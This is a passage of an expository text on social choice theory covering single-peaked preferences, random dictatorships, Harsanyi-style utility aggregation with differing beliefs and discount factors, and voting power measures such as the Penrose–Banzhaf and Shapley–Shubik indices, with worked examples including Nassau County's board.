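Majority preferences cannot cycle here because nobody ranks warm, the middle alternative, last. In a cycle, either one majority would prefer hot to cold and another cold to warm, or one would prefer cold to hot and another hot to warm. Two majorities of the same electorate always share a voter, and in either case that voter would have to rank warm last. In Condorcet's profile each alternative is last on some voter's list, so the preferences are not single-peaked however we arrange the alternatives.

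The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking. First place goes to the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other. The median voter and everyone whose favourite is further left prefer this alternative to anything on its right, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to alternatives on its left.

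In the example, Baby is the median voter, and the group's ranking is the same as Baby's. Baby is a local dictator at this profile because Papa and Mama disagree about every pair. But if Papa adopts Mama's ranking, cold beats warm by two votes to one, and Baby loses. All three bears' preferences determine which one is the median voter, and a majority vote counts each bear equally. There is no dictator as long as each voter is sometimes on the losing side.

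With an even number of voters, the group's ties may not be transitive. Suppose voter 1 ranks c above a above b and voter 2 ranks b above c above a. These rankings are single-peaked if c is in the middle. The voters tie on a against b and on b against c, but both prefer c to a. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin introduced "phantom" voters, fixed single-peaked ballots that we add to the real ones. Adding one phantom makes the total odd, so Black's result applies.

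Choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof. A voter whose favourite is to the right of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to its left, which moves the result further from what they want. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Moulin and later researchers showed that the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences are all generalisations of the median rule. Other restrictions on preferences can help less. If each voter has a least favourite point and prefers alternatives further from it, as people might when a town chooses the site of a prison, every strategy-proof rule has at most two possible outcomes.

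Black's solution works only while preferences stay single-peaked. Some political theorists argue that discussion can make preferences single-peaked, because people who disagree about the best option may come to agree on the dimension on which the options differ. The encyclopedia entry cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues with evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

### Drawing a ballot at random

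A rule that uses chance gives each alternative a probability of winning. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard calls such a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by reporting a false ranking, whatever utilities fit their true one. He gives these examples:

- Draw a ballot from a hat and elect its first choice.
- Draw two alternatives from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast.
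- Toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use.

Drawing a ballot is strategy-proof because a voter's ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then an honest ballot gets them their favourite. Drawing two alternatives and taking a majority vote between them is strategy-proof because majority voting between two alternatives is. But this second method can choose an alternative even when every voter prefers another. If all the voters rank a above b above c, there is a one in three chance that the draw will be b and c, and b will win.

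A rule is efficient if it never gives an alternative any chance of winning when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. Gibbard proved that with at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof and efficient rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots and elects that voter's first choice.

His main theorem is that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or can elect only two alternatives. If the mixture is efficient, each rule in it must be too. A rule that can elect only x or y is not efficient, because every voter might rank a third alternative above both. If a rule depends only on voter i's ballot and all the other voters submit the same ranking as i, everyone prefers i's first choice to every other alternative, so an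 efficient rule must elect it with certainty. Because the rule ignores the other ballots, it must elect i's first choice whatever they contain.

This form of unanimity narrows the strategy-proof rules to random dictatorships. It excludes the vote between two random alternatives, which is strategy-proof and treats all voters alike, but random dictatorships can do so too.

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities of drawing each of the n voters, which add up to 1. The probability that x wins is the sum of the pᵢ for the voters who rank x first. If voter i replaces x with y as their first choice, x's probability of winning falls by pᵢ and y's rises by pᵢ, whatever the other ballots are. So pᵢ is voter i's share of the influence. With two alternatives, it is also the chance that voter i's vote decides the result, since this happens exactly when the draw picks i. An ordinary dictatorship gives one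 voter a share of 1, and a uniform draw gives each voter 1/n.

Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, derived similar shares of influence without assuming strategy-proofness. They consider rules that assign choice probabilities for every set of available alternatives. They assume efficiency, a probabilistic version of independence, and regularity, which means that making more alternatives available never raises the probability of one that was already available. They show that weighted random dictatorship almost completely describes how power is distributed under such a rule.

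Majority voting violates regularity. In Condorcet's profile, b has no chance against a, c has none against b, and a has none against c. Regularity would then leave all three with no chance when all are available, which is impossible because something has to win. If we instead draw one of the three ballots at random, a beats b with probability 2/3 and b beats a with probability 1/3. When c becomes available, each alternative wins with probability 1/3, so neither a nor b has gained.

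Under a random dictatorship, the power of a coalition is the sum of its members' shares. If everyone has an equal share and 60 percent of the voters prefer a to b, a beats b with probability 0.6, whereas under majority voting it would certainly win. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social Choice* finds that the power of coalitions still adds up in this way when the lottery is over sets of alternatives, if there are at least four alternatives and the rule satisfies similar conditions.

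### What random dictatorship costs

With equal shares, every voter has the same chance of deciding, but one person still makes each decision. If 99 of 100 voters want a and one wants b, b wins with probability 1/100.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that the rule also leaves no room for compromise. Suppose ten voters have ten different favourites and all rank k second. k would beat each of the others by nine votes to one in a majority vote, but it can never win under a random dictatorship. If each voter's utility is 1 for their favourite, 0.9 for k and 0 for the rest, drawing a ballot gives everyone an expected utility of only 0.1, so all ten would prefer to have k for certain.

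We could therefore require a stronger form of efficiency, in which the rule never chooses a lottery when every voter prefers another. Gibbard proved that with at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that meets this standard must have an ordinary dictator, so it cannot share power among voters.

Brandt and colleagues instead weaken the conditions. They show that with m alternatives, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than a 2/m chance of winning to an alternative that beats every other by majority. Gibbard's vote between two random alternatives reaches this limit, because such an alternative wins whenever it is drawn. With eleven alternatives, as in the example, k would win with probability 2/11, or about 18 percent.

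Allowing a small amount of inefficiency does not help much. If a strategy-proof rule for m alternatives never gives an alternative a probability above β when everyone prefers another one, then at least a fraction 1 − mβ of the rule is a random dictatorship. With four alternatives and a limit of 1 percent, the rule must act as a random dictatorship at least 96 percent of the time and can follow some other strategy-proof rule only the rest of the time. Favoring widely acceptable alternatives also requires some inefficiency. With four alternatives and at least five voters, a strategy-proof rule that guarantees a 30 percent probability to an alternative that beats all the others must sometimes give 20 percent to one that everybody likes less than another.

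### Selecting a set of alternatives

A committee might choose a shortlist and leave the final decision to a later stage. Whether a voter gains by lying then depends on how they compare shortlists. One approach assumes that each voter assigns every alternative a prior probability of being the final choice, then conditions these probabilities on the choice coming from the shortlist. Between two shortlists, the voter prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

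Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, give an example in which a voter's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, and the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the list contains only a and c, their probabilities become 5/7 and 2/7, so its expected utility is 11/7, which is less than the utility of 2 from having b for certain. With a uniform prior, which gives all alternatives the same probability, the list's expected utility would also be 2.

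In 2001 the economist Salvador Barberà and colleagues showed that if all voters have uniform priors, strategy-proofness and unanimity allow only dictatorships and rules that select the favourites of two fixed voters. Unanimity here means that if all voters have the same favourite, the rule selects it alone. Under a two-voter rule, the two share power equally, since each expects their favourite to have a 50% chance when they disagree.

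The method does not extend to three voters. Suppose voter 1's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, while voter 2's favourite is a and voter 3's is c. If voter 1 is honest, the rule selects a and c, which gives voter 1 an expected utility of 5. If voter 1 claims to prefer b, the rule selects all three, which raises that expected utility to about 6.3. A random dictatorship with equal shares would remove this incentive to lie by choosing a with probability 2/3 when voter 1 is honest, but a list cannot show that two voters chose a.

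Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers*, shows that even sharing between two people depends on the uniform priors. If at most one voter has a uniform prior, dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity. To see how sharing fails, suppose voter 1 has the same utilities as before but thinks the prior chances of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and voter 2's favourite is c. If voter 1 votes honestly, the rule selects a and c, so a has a chance of only 1/4 and voter 1's expected utility is 2.5. If voter 1 claims to prefer b, the rule selects b and c, so b has a chance of 2/3 and voter 1's expected utility rises to 6.

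Under any non-uniform prior, a voter who shares power can, for some utilities, do better by naming a slightly less attractive alternative that is more likely to survive the later stage. A dictator has no reason to do this, because their favourite is the only alternative on the list.

Karmokar and colleagues ask whether choosing the list at random allows more sharing. If voters can have any prior, the only strategy-proof rules that satisfy unanimity are random dictatorships, which always select one voter's favourite alone. If all priors are uniform and there are at least four alternatives, the rule may also draw a pair of voters, with fixed probabilities, and select both their favourites. It can give every pair the same chance, so all voters have equal power. With three alternatives and at least four voters, there are also rules that are not mixtures of one-person and two-person rules.

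## Utility weights, differing beliefs and differing patience

A ballot that ranks a above b looks the same whether the voter barely prefers a or would give up almost anything to get it. To account for the difference, a group could collect each person's utilities and base its ranking on them. Whether this avoids a dictator depends on whether we can compare one person's utilities with another's.

### Intensities without comparisons

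Arrow's view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice theory, was that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A less strict position is that we can compare the strengths of one person's preferences with each other, but not with the strengths of anyone else's. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this position still leads to Arrow's conclusion.

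If people's utilities have no common scale, the group's ranking must stay the same when we multiply one person's utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. Suppose also that the group's ranking of a and b depends only on people's utilities for a and b. Take two profiles of utilities, where each person ranks a and b the same way in both. Someone's utilities for a and b might be 10 and 2 in the first profile, and 5 and 4 in the second. Dividing the first pair by 8 and adding 3.75 turns it into the second pair.

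We can do the same for everyone, so the group must rank a and b the same way in both profiles. The utilities for other alternatives may still differ, but they don't affect this ranking. The group's ranking of a and b therefore depends only on how each person ranks them, which is Arrow's independence condition. If the rule also satisfies his other conditions, it has a dictator.

With a common scale, the group can add up the utilities. The totals always give a ranking, respect unanimity and count everyone equally. Comparing a with b requires only the utilities for a and b. Sen argued that a planner who evaluates policies may need this kind of comparable information. The encyclopedia entry points out that relying on rankings alone is easier to justify in an election.

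### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities that starts from choices under risk. His theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A person maximises expected utility if we can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average, weighted by probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises as follows:

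- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every person thinks lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers p, so does the group.

The third premise is a strong form of unanimity. The theorem concludes that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

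W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

To see why, suppose two lotteries give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. A biased coin gives weighted averages instead. The only functions that preserve these averages are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

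In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato describes how the utility weights depend on the form of unanimity required. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative, so the group can count one person's gain as a loss. If the group must also rank p at least as high as q whenever everyone does, no weight is negative, but some may be zero. The strong form of unanimity makes every weight positive.

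In a dictatorship, one person's weight is positive and everyone else's is zero. Strong unanimity rules this out because it requires the group to follow anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent. But it sets no minimum weight, so one person could still have a million times the weight of everyone else combined.

Harsanyi's theorem does not conflict with Arrow's, because it concerns a single profile and has no condition linking that profile to others. The weights could therefore change whenever people's preferences do. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) describe this as one of Sen's main objections, since a rule whose weights depend on the utilities is not really utilitarian. They hold people's preferences fixed but let the utility scales representing those preferences vary, and require the group to rank outcomes using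 only the resulting numbers. The same weights must then apply on every scale, and a further condition that treats everyone alike makes the weights equal. This works only because their framework allows the group's ranking to change when one person's utilities are rescaled, which Sen's result does not allow.

Other critics reject the second premise. Suppose two people want a medicine that can't be divided, and the group thinks giving it to either person would be equally good. A group that maximises expected utility must then be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the medicine to person 1. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both people a chance.

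### What a weight is worth

Suppose two people have exactly opposite utilities, so that u₂ = −u₁, and their weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The group's utility is

W = 0.51u₁ − 0.49u₁ = 0.02u₁

The group therefore ranks every outcome and every lottery as person 1 does. The two people disagree about everything, and a weight of 0.51 is enough for person 1 to prevail every time. In a random dictatorship, a share of 0.51 would give person 1 only a 51 percent chance of deciding.

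This control depends on the profile. If person 1 prefers a to b by 1 unit and person 2 prefers b to a by 10, b wins by 4.9 to 0.51 after weighting. If the same weights apply at every profile, person 1 is therefore not a dictator in Arrow's sense. A person's probability of being pivotal depends on their weight, how strong people's preferences are, and how often those preferences conflict.

The weights also depend on the scale chosen for each person's utilities. Multiplying all of person 1's utilities by 100 leaves their preferences over lotteries unchanged, but we then have to divide person 1's weight by 100 to keep the group's decisions the same. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.005 and 0.5, which gives person 2 about 99 percent of the total weight without changing any decision. A small weight therefore means little unless the utilities share a common scale, although a weight of zero means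 the same thing on any scale.

One way to fix the scale is to give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Adding up these utilities is called relative utilitarianism, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) credits Florian Brandl with a 2021 theorem that leads to a rule of this type. A drawback is that the method gives the same range to someone choosing between flavours of ice cream and someone whose life is at stake.

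Even one person's scale is open to dispute. If someone is indifferent between a comfortable income for certain and a coin toss between poverty and wealth, their utility for the comfortable income must be exactly halfway between their utilities for poverty and wealth. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that this utility may not measure well-being. The person might be almost as well off with a comfortable income as with wealth, and then adding utilities would not be the same as adding well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" did not clearly refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. This reply does not address how to compare one person's well-being with another's.

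### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In practice, people often disagree about what a policy will do as well as about what they want. Suppose person 1 thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and person 2 thinks it is 0.4. Each evaluates plans by expected utility, using their own probabilities. If the group respects unanimity, it must still use a weighted sum of these two expected utilities. With equal weights, this is how much each person's utilities count in each kind of weather:

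| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's utilities | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Person 2's utilities | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Person 1's utilities count twice as much as person 2's if it rains, but only a third as much if it does not. A group with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities would need this ratio to be the same in both cases. Changing the two people's weights cannot make the ratios equal, because it multiplies both by the same number. So if the two people's utilities differ enough, the group can have a single ratio only if one person's weight is zero.

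Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, considers two people who have different beliefs and whose utilities are not rescaled or reversed versions of each other. If the group maximises expected utility, it can respect unanimity only by adopting both the beliefs and the utilities of one person. It cannot satisfy the strong form of unanimity at all, because even a dictatorship ignores the other person's preferences when the dictator is indifferent.

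Mongin also shows what happens with more people:

- If nobody's probabilities are a combination of the others' probabilities, the group must adopt one person's utilities.
- If nobody's utilities are a combination of the others' utilities, with or without an added constant, the group must adopt one person's probabilities.
- If both conditions hold, the same person supplies both.

In these conditions, a combination is a sum whose coefficients may be negative. Mongin (1993) points out in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that sharing may be possible when both conditions fail. Suppose three people put the chance of rain at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, and person 3's utility for each outcome is the sum of the other two people's. If we give them weights of 3, 1 and 1, the group behaves as if the chance of rain were 0.6 and its utility were 2u₁ + u₂. This satisfies strong unanimity, although all three people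 have different beliefs and utilities. But it depends on person 3's utilities being a combination of the other two people's. If there are four or more possible outcomes, a small change to those utilities can make this no longer true, and sharing is then impossible again.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) had reached a similar conclusion by studying procedures rather than a single profile. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs, and its utilities only on individual utilities. They also require the group to adopt any beliefs that everyone shares, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They prove that such a procedure always takes the group's beliefs from one person.

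The group could avoid the problem by letting its utilities depend on the weather. Mongin shows that a weighted sum then satisfies every form of unanimity, whatever people's beliefs are. But we can no longer work out what the group believes, because doubling its utilities in rain has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of rain. If extra assumptions fix the probabilities, versions of the impossibility return for any set of states in which people's utilities differ enough.

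### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another response is to question unanimity itself. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each also believes he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning. At exactly 85 percent, his expected utility from the duel is

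0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10

Both therefore prefer fighting to not fighting, and unanimity requires the group to prefer it too. But each man wants to fight only if he believes his chance of winning is above five in six, and the two beliefs cannot both be correct. Whoever wins, the equally weighted sum of their utilities is 1 − 5 = −4, so a group that used this sum would reject the duel whatever it believed about the odds.

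Philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that a shared preference should bind the group only if people also share their reasons for it. The two gentlemen might each be reasoning well from what they believe, but their reasons conflict, and an observer cannot accept both. Mongin argues that the problem can also arise when nobody is uncertain.

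Gilboa and his co-authors therefore restrict unanimity to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. The condition does not apply to the duel, because the men disagree about the odds. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that the men's agreement is not a good reason for society to endorse the duel, but they do not argue against holding it.

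Under this condition, the group's utilities are a linear combination of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a linear combination of individual beliefs. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition does not mention them directly. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half, and compare two bets. The first yields x if the event happens and y if not, while the second swaps the prizes. Everyone is indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too. If the group prefers x to y, it must then give the event a probability of one half. The full proof extends this to all events by assuming that people can divide events as finely as they like.

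The restriction makes sharing possible but does not require it. Gilboa and colleagues note that a dictatorship still satisfies their condition, and that ruling it out takes further conditions that make all the weights positive.

*Bayesian social aggregation* argues that agreed probabilities can also be misleading when people have private information. Suppose there are three possible states, Ann has ruled out the third, Bob has ruled out the first, and each considers the remaining two equally likely. Both give the second state a probability of one half, so both are indifferent to a bet that gives each of them 1 unit of utility in that state and takes 1 from each otherwise. Under the restricted condition, the group must be indifferent too. But if Ann and Bob pooled their information, they would know the second state was the true one and would both want the bet.

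Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead require that everyone prefer the option and that some single belief would justify all their preferences. This excludes the duel. It covers a project that two investors favour because one thinks it has a 60 percent chance of success and the other 70 percent, if a 65 percent chance would be enough for both. The earlier restriction would not cover this project, because the investors disagree about its chances.

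### The better predictor gains weight

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) instead keeps full unanimity and lets each person's weight depend on what happens. It considers a machine that acts for two parties, such as two countries deploying an AI system together or a couple buying a household robot. A plan for the machine is efficient if no other plan is better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs.

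In one example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to sharing the cake equally, which gives them 20 each.

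The colour does not affect how much anyone enjoys the cake. A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's expected utilities would therefore have no reason to favour Alice when it saw red and Bob when it saw green. Critch proves that no fixed weights produce this plan, and that every plan fixed weights do produce is worse for Alice or for Bob.

Under an efficient plan, each person's weight after a series of observations is proportional to

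starting weight × the probability that person gave to those observations

Suppose two people start with equal weights and the machine makes ten observations. Person 1 had given each observed outcome a probability of 0.8, while person 2 had given it 0.4. Each observation doubles person 1's weight relative to person 2's, so after ten the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Person 1 then has 99.9 percent of the weight, and the machine follows person 1's wishes unless person 2 has far more at stake.

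The weights can also move the other way. Suppose the two are predicting daily rain, and person 1 always says 0.8 while person 2 always says 0.4. Each wet day doubles person 1's relative weight. Each dry day divides it by three, because person 1 gave a dry day a probability of 0.2 and person 2 gave it 0.6. After eight wet days and two dry ones, the ratio of person 1's weight to person 2's is 256 to 9, or about 28 to 1. After six wet days and four dry ones, it is 64 to 81, slightly in favour of person 2.

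The machine updates the weights on two people's utilities much as a scientist updates the odds between two theories. Critch's proof treats the machine as if it were uncertain which of two packages was correct, person 1's beliefs and utilities or person 2's. Evidence for a person's beliefs therefore also raises the weight of their utilities, even though good forecasting does not make someone's wishes more important.

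Both people accept this in advance because each expects to win the bet. In the cake example, their expected utilities add up to 54, but the plan always produces a total of 30, and sharing the cake would produce 40. Their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs, as in the duel, so anyone who rejects spurious unanimity has little reason to call the plan efficient. Critch assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and notes that they may have an incentive to misreport those beliefs. Efficiency does not determine the starting weights, since a plan that considers only person 1's wishes is also efficient.

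### The patient person gains weight

Weights can also shift when people agree about the facts but differ in patience. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values a unit of utility next period as much as 0.9 units now. Suppose another person's discount factor is 0.5, and the group adds their discounted utilities with equal starting weights. The ratio of their weights in period t is then 0.9ᵗ to 0.5ᵗ, or 1.8ᵗ to 1.

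| Period | Patient person's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 5 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

If the two people consume separately, the shift can affect how much each receives. For example, if each person's utility is the logarithm of their own consumption, the plan with the highest total gives the patient person 99.7 percent of all consumption in period ten. The impatient person agrees to this because, at the start, they place almost no value on consumption that far ahead.

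But the group may later change its mind. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose between 10 units of utility for each of them today and 15 each tomorrow. The total discounted utility is 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10 units now. If we postpone both options by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15 units. When the next day arrives, they face the original choice and prefer the 10 units again.

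To follow its original plan, the household has to give Patience more and more weight as time passes. If it goes back to equal weights every day, it will keep reversing its decisions. The two approaches always lead to the same decisions only if everyone with any weight has the same discount factor.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this difficulty extends beyond weighted sums. In their model, everyone shares one stream of consumption, and each person discounts the future at a constant rate. They call a group time-consistent if postponing two plans by the same amount never changes which it prefers, and if periods in which the plans are identical do not affect the comparison. They also require the group to respect unanimity and its utility to change smoothly with consumption. The group's discount factor must then equal some member's. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group's preferences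 over plans are exactly those of one person.

The following example shows why a group whose members have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 cannot compromise on 0.7. Suppose utility is proportional to consumption, and a proposal would add 48 units of consumption now, take away 140 in the next period and add 100 in the period after that.

| Discount factor | Now | Next period | Period after | Total |
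|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +48 | −126 | +81 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +48 | −70 | +25 | +3 |
| 0.7 (group) | +48 | −98 | +49 | −1 |

Both members want the proposal, the patient one for the gain at the end and the impatient one for the gain at the start, but the group would reject it. We can construct a similar proposal for any group discount factor between theirs, as long as there are at least three periods. With only two periods, and members who differ only in patience, a group that uses the average discount factor respects unanimity.

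Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result allows a different dictator at each profile. For example, a group might always adopt the preferences of whoever is most patient. But at any one profile, it can take account of only one person's patience.

Majority voting does not let the group settle on the member with the median discount factor either. Suppose three people have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and compare a constant plan with two alternatives. Plan B changes consumption in the first three periods by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes it by +2, −6 and +3. The table gives each plan's value relative to the constant one.

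| Discount factor | Constant plan | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Plan B beats the constant plan by two votes to one, plan C beats plan B, and the constant plan beats plan C, which is Condorcet's cycle again. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles always exist when there are at least three voters with the same utility for each period's consumption, no majority shares a discount factor, and the available plans are unrestricted.

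If the group has to give something up, it could accept that its plans will change. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, argues for representing a decision maker's preferences by a sequence of utility functions instead of a single one. Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose streams of payments for other people with different discount factors. They controlled the discount factors by using coloured tokens with different cash values in place of real delays. About three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the same way as Constantine and Patience's household, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

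## Measuring the influence of a voter

The number of votes a person has, like a utility weight, can be a poor guide to their influence, meaning their probability of being pivotal. A shareholder with 49 percent of the votes in a company can never change a majority decision if one other shareholder has 51 percent.

### The probability of being pivotal

Suppose n voters choose between two alternatives, which we code as +1 and −1. Voter i's vote is xᵢ, and a rule f turns the list of votes x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a result of +1 or −1. Under impartial culture, each voter chooses +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Voter i's influence is then

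Infᵢ(f) = the probability that the result changes if we replace xᵢ with −xᵢ

A dictator has an influence of 1, and everyone else has 0. Under majority voting among three people, a voter is pivotal when the other two disagree, so each has an influence of 1/2. With a larger odd number n of voters, a voter is pivotal when the others split evenly, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)). This is about 0.08 for 101 voters and 1 in 1,250 for a million. Influence falls with the square root of the number of voters, so when the electorate is 100 times larger, each voter still has about a tenth of the influence.

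A rule can make everyone's influence tiny by almost always giving the same result. If a proposal needs all n votes to pass, each voter is pivotal only when all the others vote yes, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Keeping influence low is harder under a balanced rule, which gives each result half the time. The computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial found a nearly balanced rule that keeps it low. Their rule divides the voters into "tribes" of equal size and passes a proposal if at least one tribe supports it unanimously.

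With 710 tribes of ten voters each, a proposal passes about half the time. A voter is pivotal only if the other nine members of their tribe vote yes and no other tribe is unanimous, so each voter's influence is

(1/2)⁹ × (1 − 1/1,024)⁷⁰⁹ ≈ 0.001

Majority voting among the same number of people would give each voter nearly ten times as much influence. If we choose the tribe size to keep the rule close to balanced, each voter's influence is about ln n / n in a very large electorate of n voters.

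Parity is at the other extreme. Its result is the product of all the votes, so changing any single vote reverses the result and every voter has an influence of 1. With an odd number of voters, parity respects unanimity, though O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, doubts that any real election has used it.

| Rule | Influence of each voter | Sum of influences |
|---|---|---|
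| Dictatorship | 1 for the dictator, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Majority of three | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Majority of n | about √(2/(πn)) | about √(2n/π) |
| Tribes | about ln n / n | about ln n |
| Parity | 1 | n |

The sum of the voters' influences is the average number of pivotal voters, which can be anything from 0 to n, so influences are not shares of a fixed total. Mittal, in *Basic concepts in Fourier analysis*, points out that under parity each voter has the same influence as a dictator. We therefore also have to look at everyone else's influence to tell whether someone is a dictator.

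The influences under a balanced rule sum to at least 1, and Mossel shows that the sum is exactly 1 only if the group always follows one voter's choice or always does the opposite of it. A dictatorship therefore concentrates influence in one person and minimises the total. Among monotone rules, majority voting has the largest total.

Under a monotone rule, this total determines how many voters agree with the result on average. A pivotal voter always gets the result they voted for, and any other voter gets it half the time, so voter i's vote matches the result with probability (1 + Infᵢ)/2. Summed over 101 voters, these probabilities give an average of 54.5 voters who agree with the result under majority voting, compared with 51 under a dictatorship. Feys (2015), in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, connects this with Rousseau's 1762 argument that elections should maximise the number of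 voters who agree with the outcome.

### Nassau County's board

The British scientist Lionel Penrose introduced this measure of influence in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in the 1960s while challenging the voting system of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York. The measure is now called the Penrose–Banzhaf index.

The board had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass. Any two of the first three members had at least 59 votes together, which was enough. If only one of the three was in favour, the proposal could get at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 votes. A proposal therefore passed exactly when at least two of the first three members voted for it.

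| Votes | Share of all votes | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 27% | 1/2 |
| 31 | 27% | 1/2 |
| 28 | 24% | 1/2 |
| 21 | 18% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0 |

The member with 21 votes had no more influence than the members with two. Banzhaf wrote that these three representatives "may as well stay home", except for their ability to persuade the others. With a slightly higher quota of 60, members with 31 and 28 votes would together have been one vote short, and any of the three could have tipped the balance. Each would then have had an influence of 1/16, although one had more than ten times as many votes as either of the others.

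These figures depend on the assumption that members vote independently. The two members with 31 votes both represented the town of Hempstead. If they had always voted together, Hempstead would have been a dictator, because their 62 votes would have carried every proposal they supported and the others' 53 votes could not have passed anything they opposed.

Several American court cases have since involved Banzhaf's index. Nassau County later adopted another weighted voting system, which was the subject of the federal lawsuit *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993). According to the complaint, Banzhaf had devised that system.

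### The Shapley–Shubik index

Another common measure of power is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. A voter's index is the probability that they cast the decisive vote when voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in a random order. Each order has exactly one decisive voter, so the indices sum to 1.

Suppose three voters have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 3. The first voter is pivotal unless the other two both vote no, so their Penrose–Banzhaf index is 3/4. Each of the others is pivotal only if the first voter votes yes and the other one-vote voter votes no, which gives an index of 1/4. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the first voter is decisive in every order except those where they come first, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

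The two indices rest on different assumptions about how people vote. The Shapley–Shubik index is a voter's chance of being pivotal when a level of support is chosen at random between 0 and 100 percent and each voter then votes yes with that probability. Many proposals are therefore very popular or very unpopular, and close votes are rarer than under impartial culture. In a majority vote among a million people, a voter's chance of being pivotal is one in a million, compared with one in 1,250 under impartial culture. Impartial culture is convenient for comparing rules, but it can greatly overstate how often one vote decides a real election.

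### Writing a rule as a polynomial

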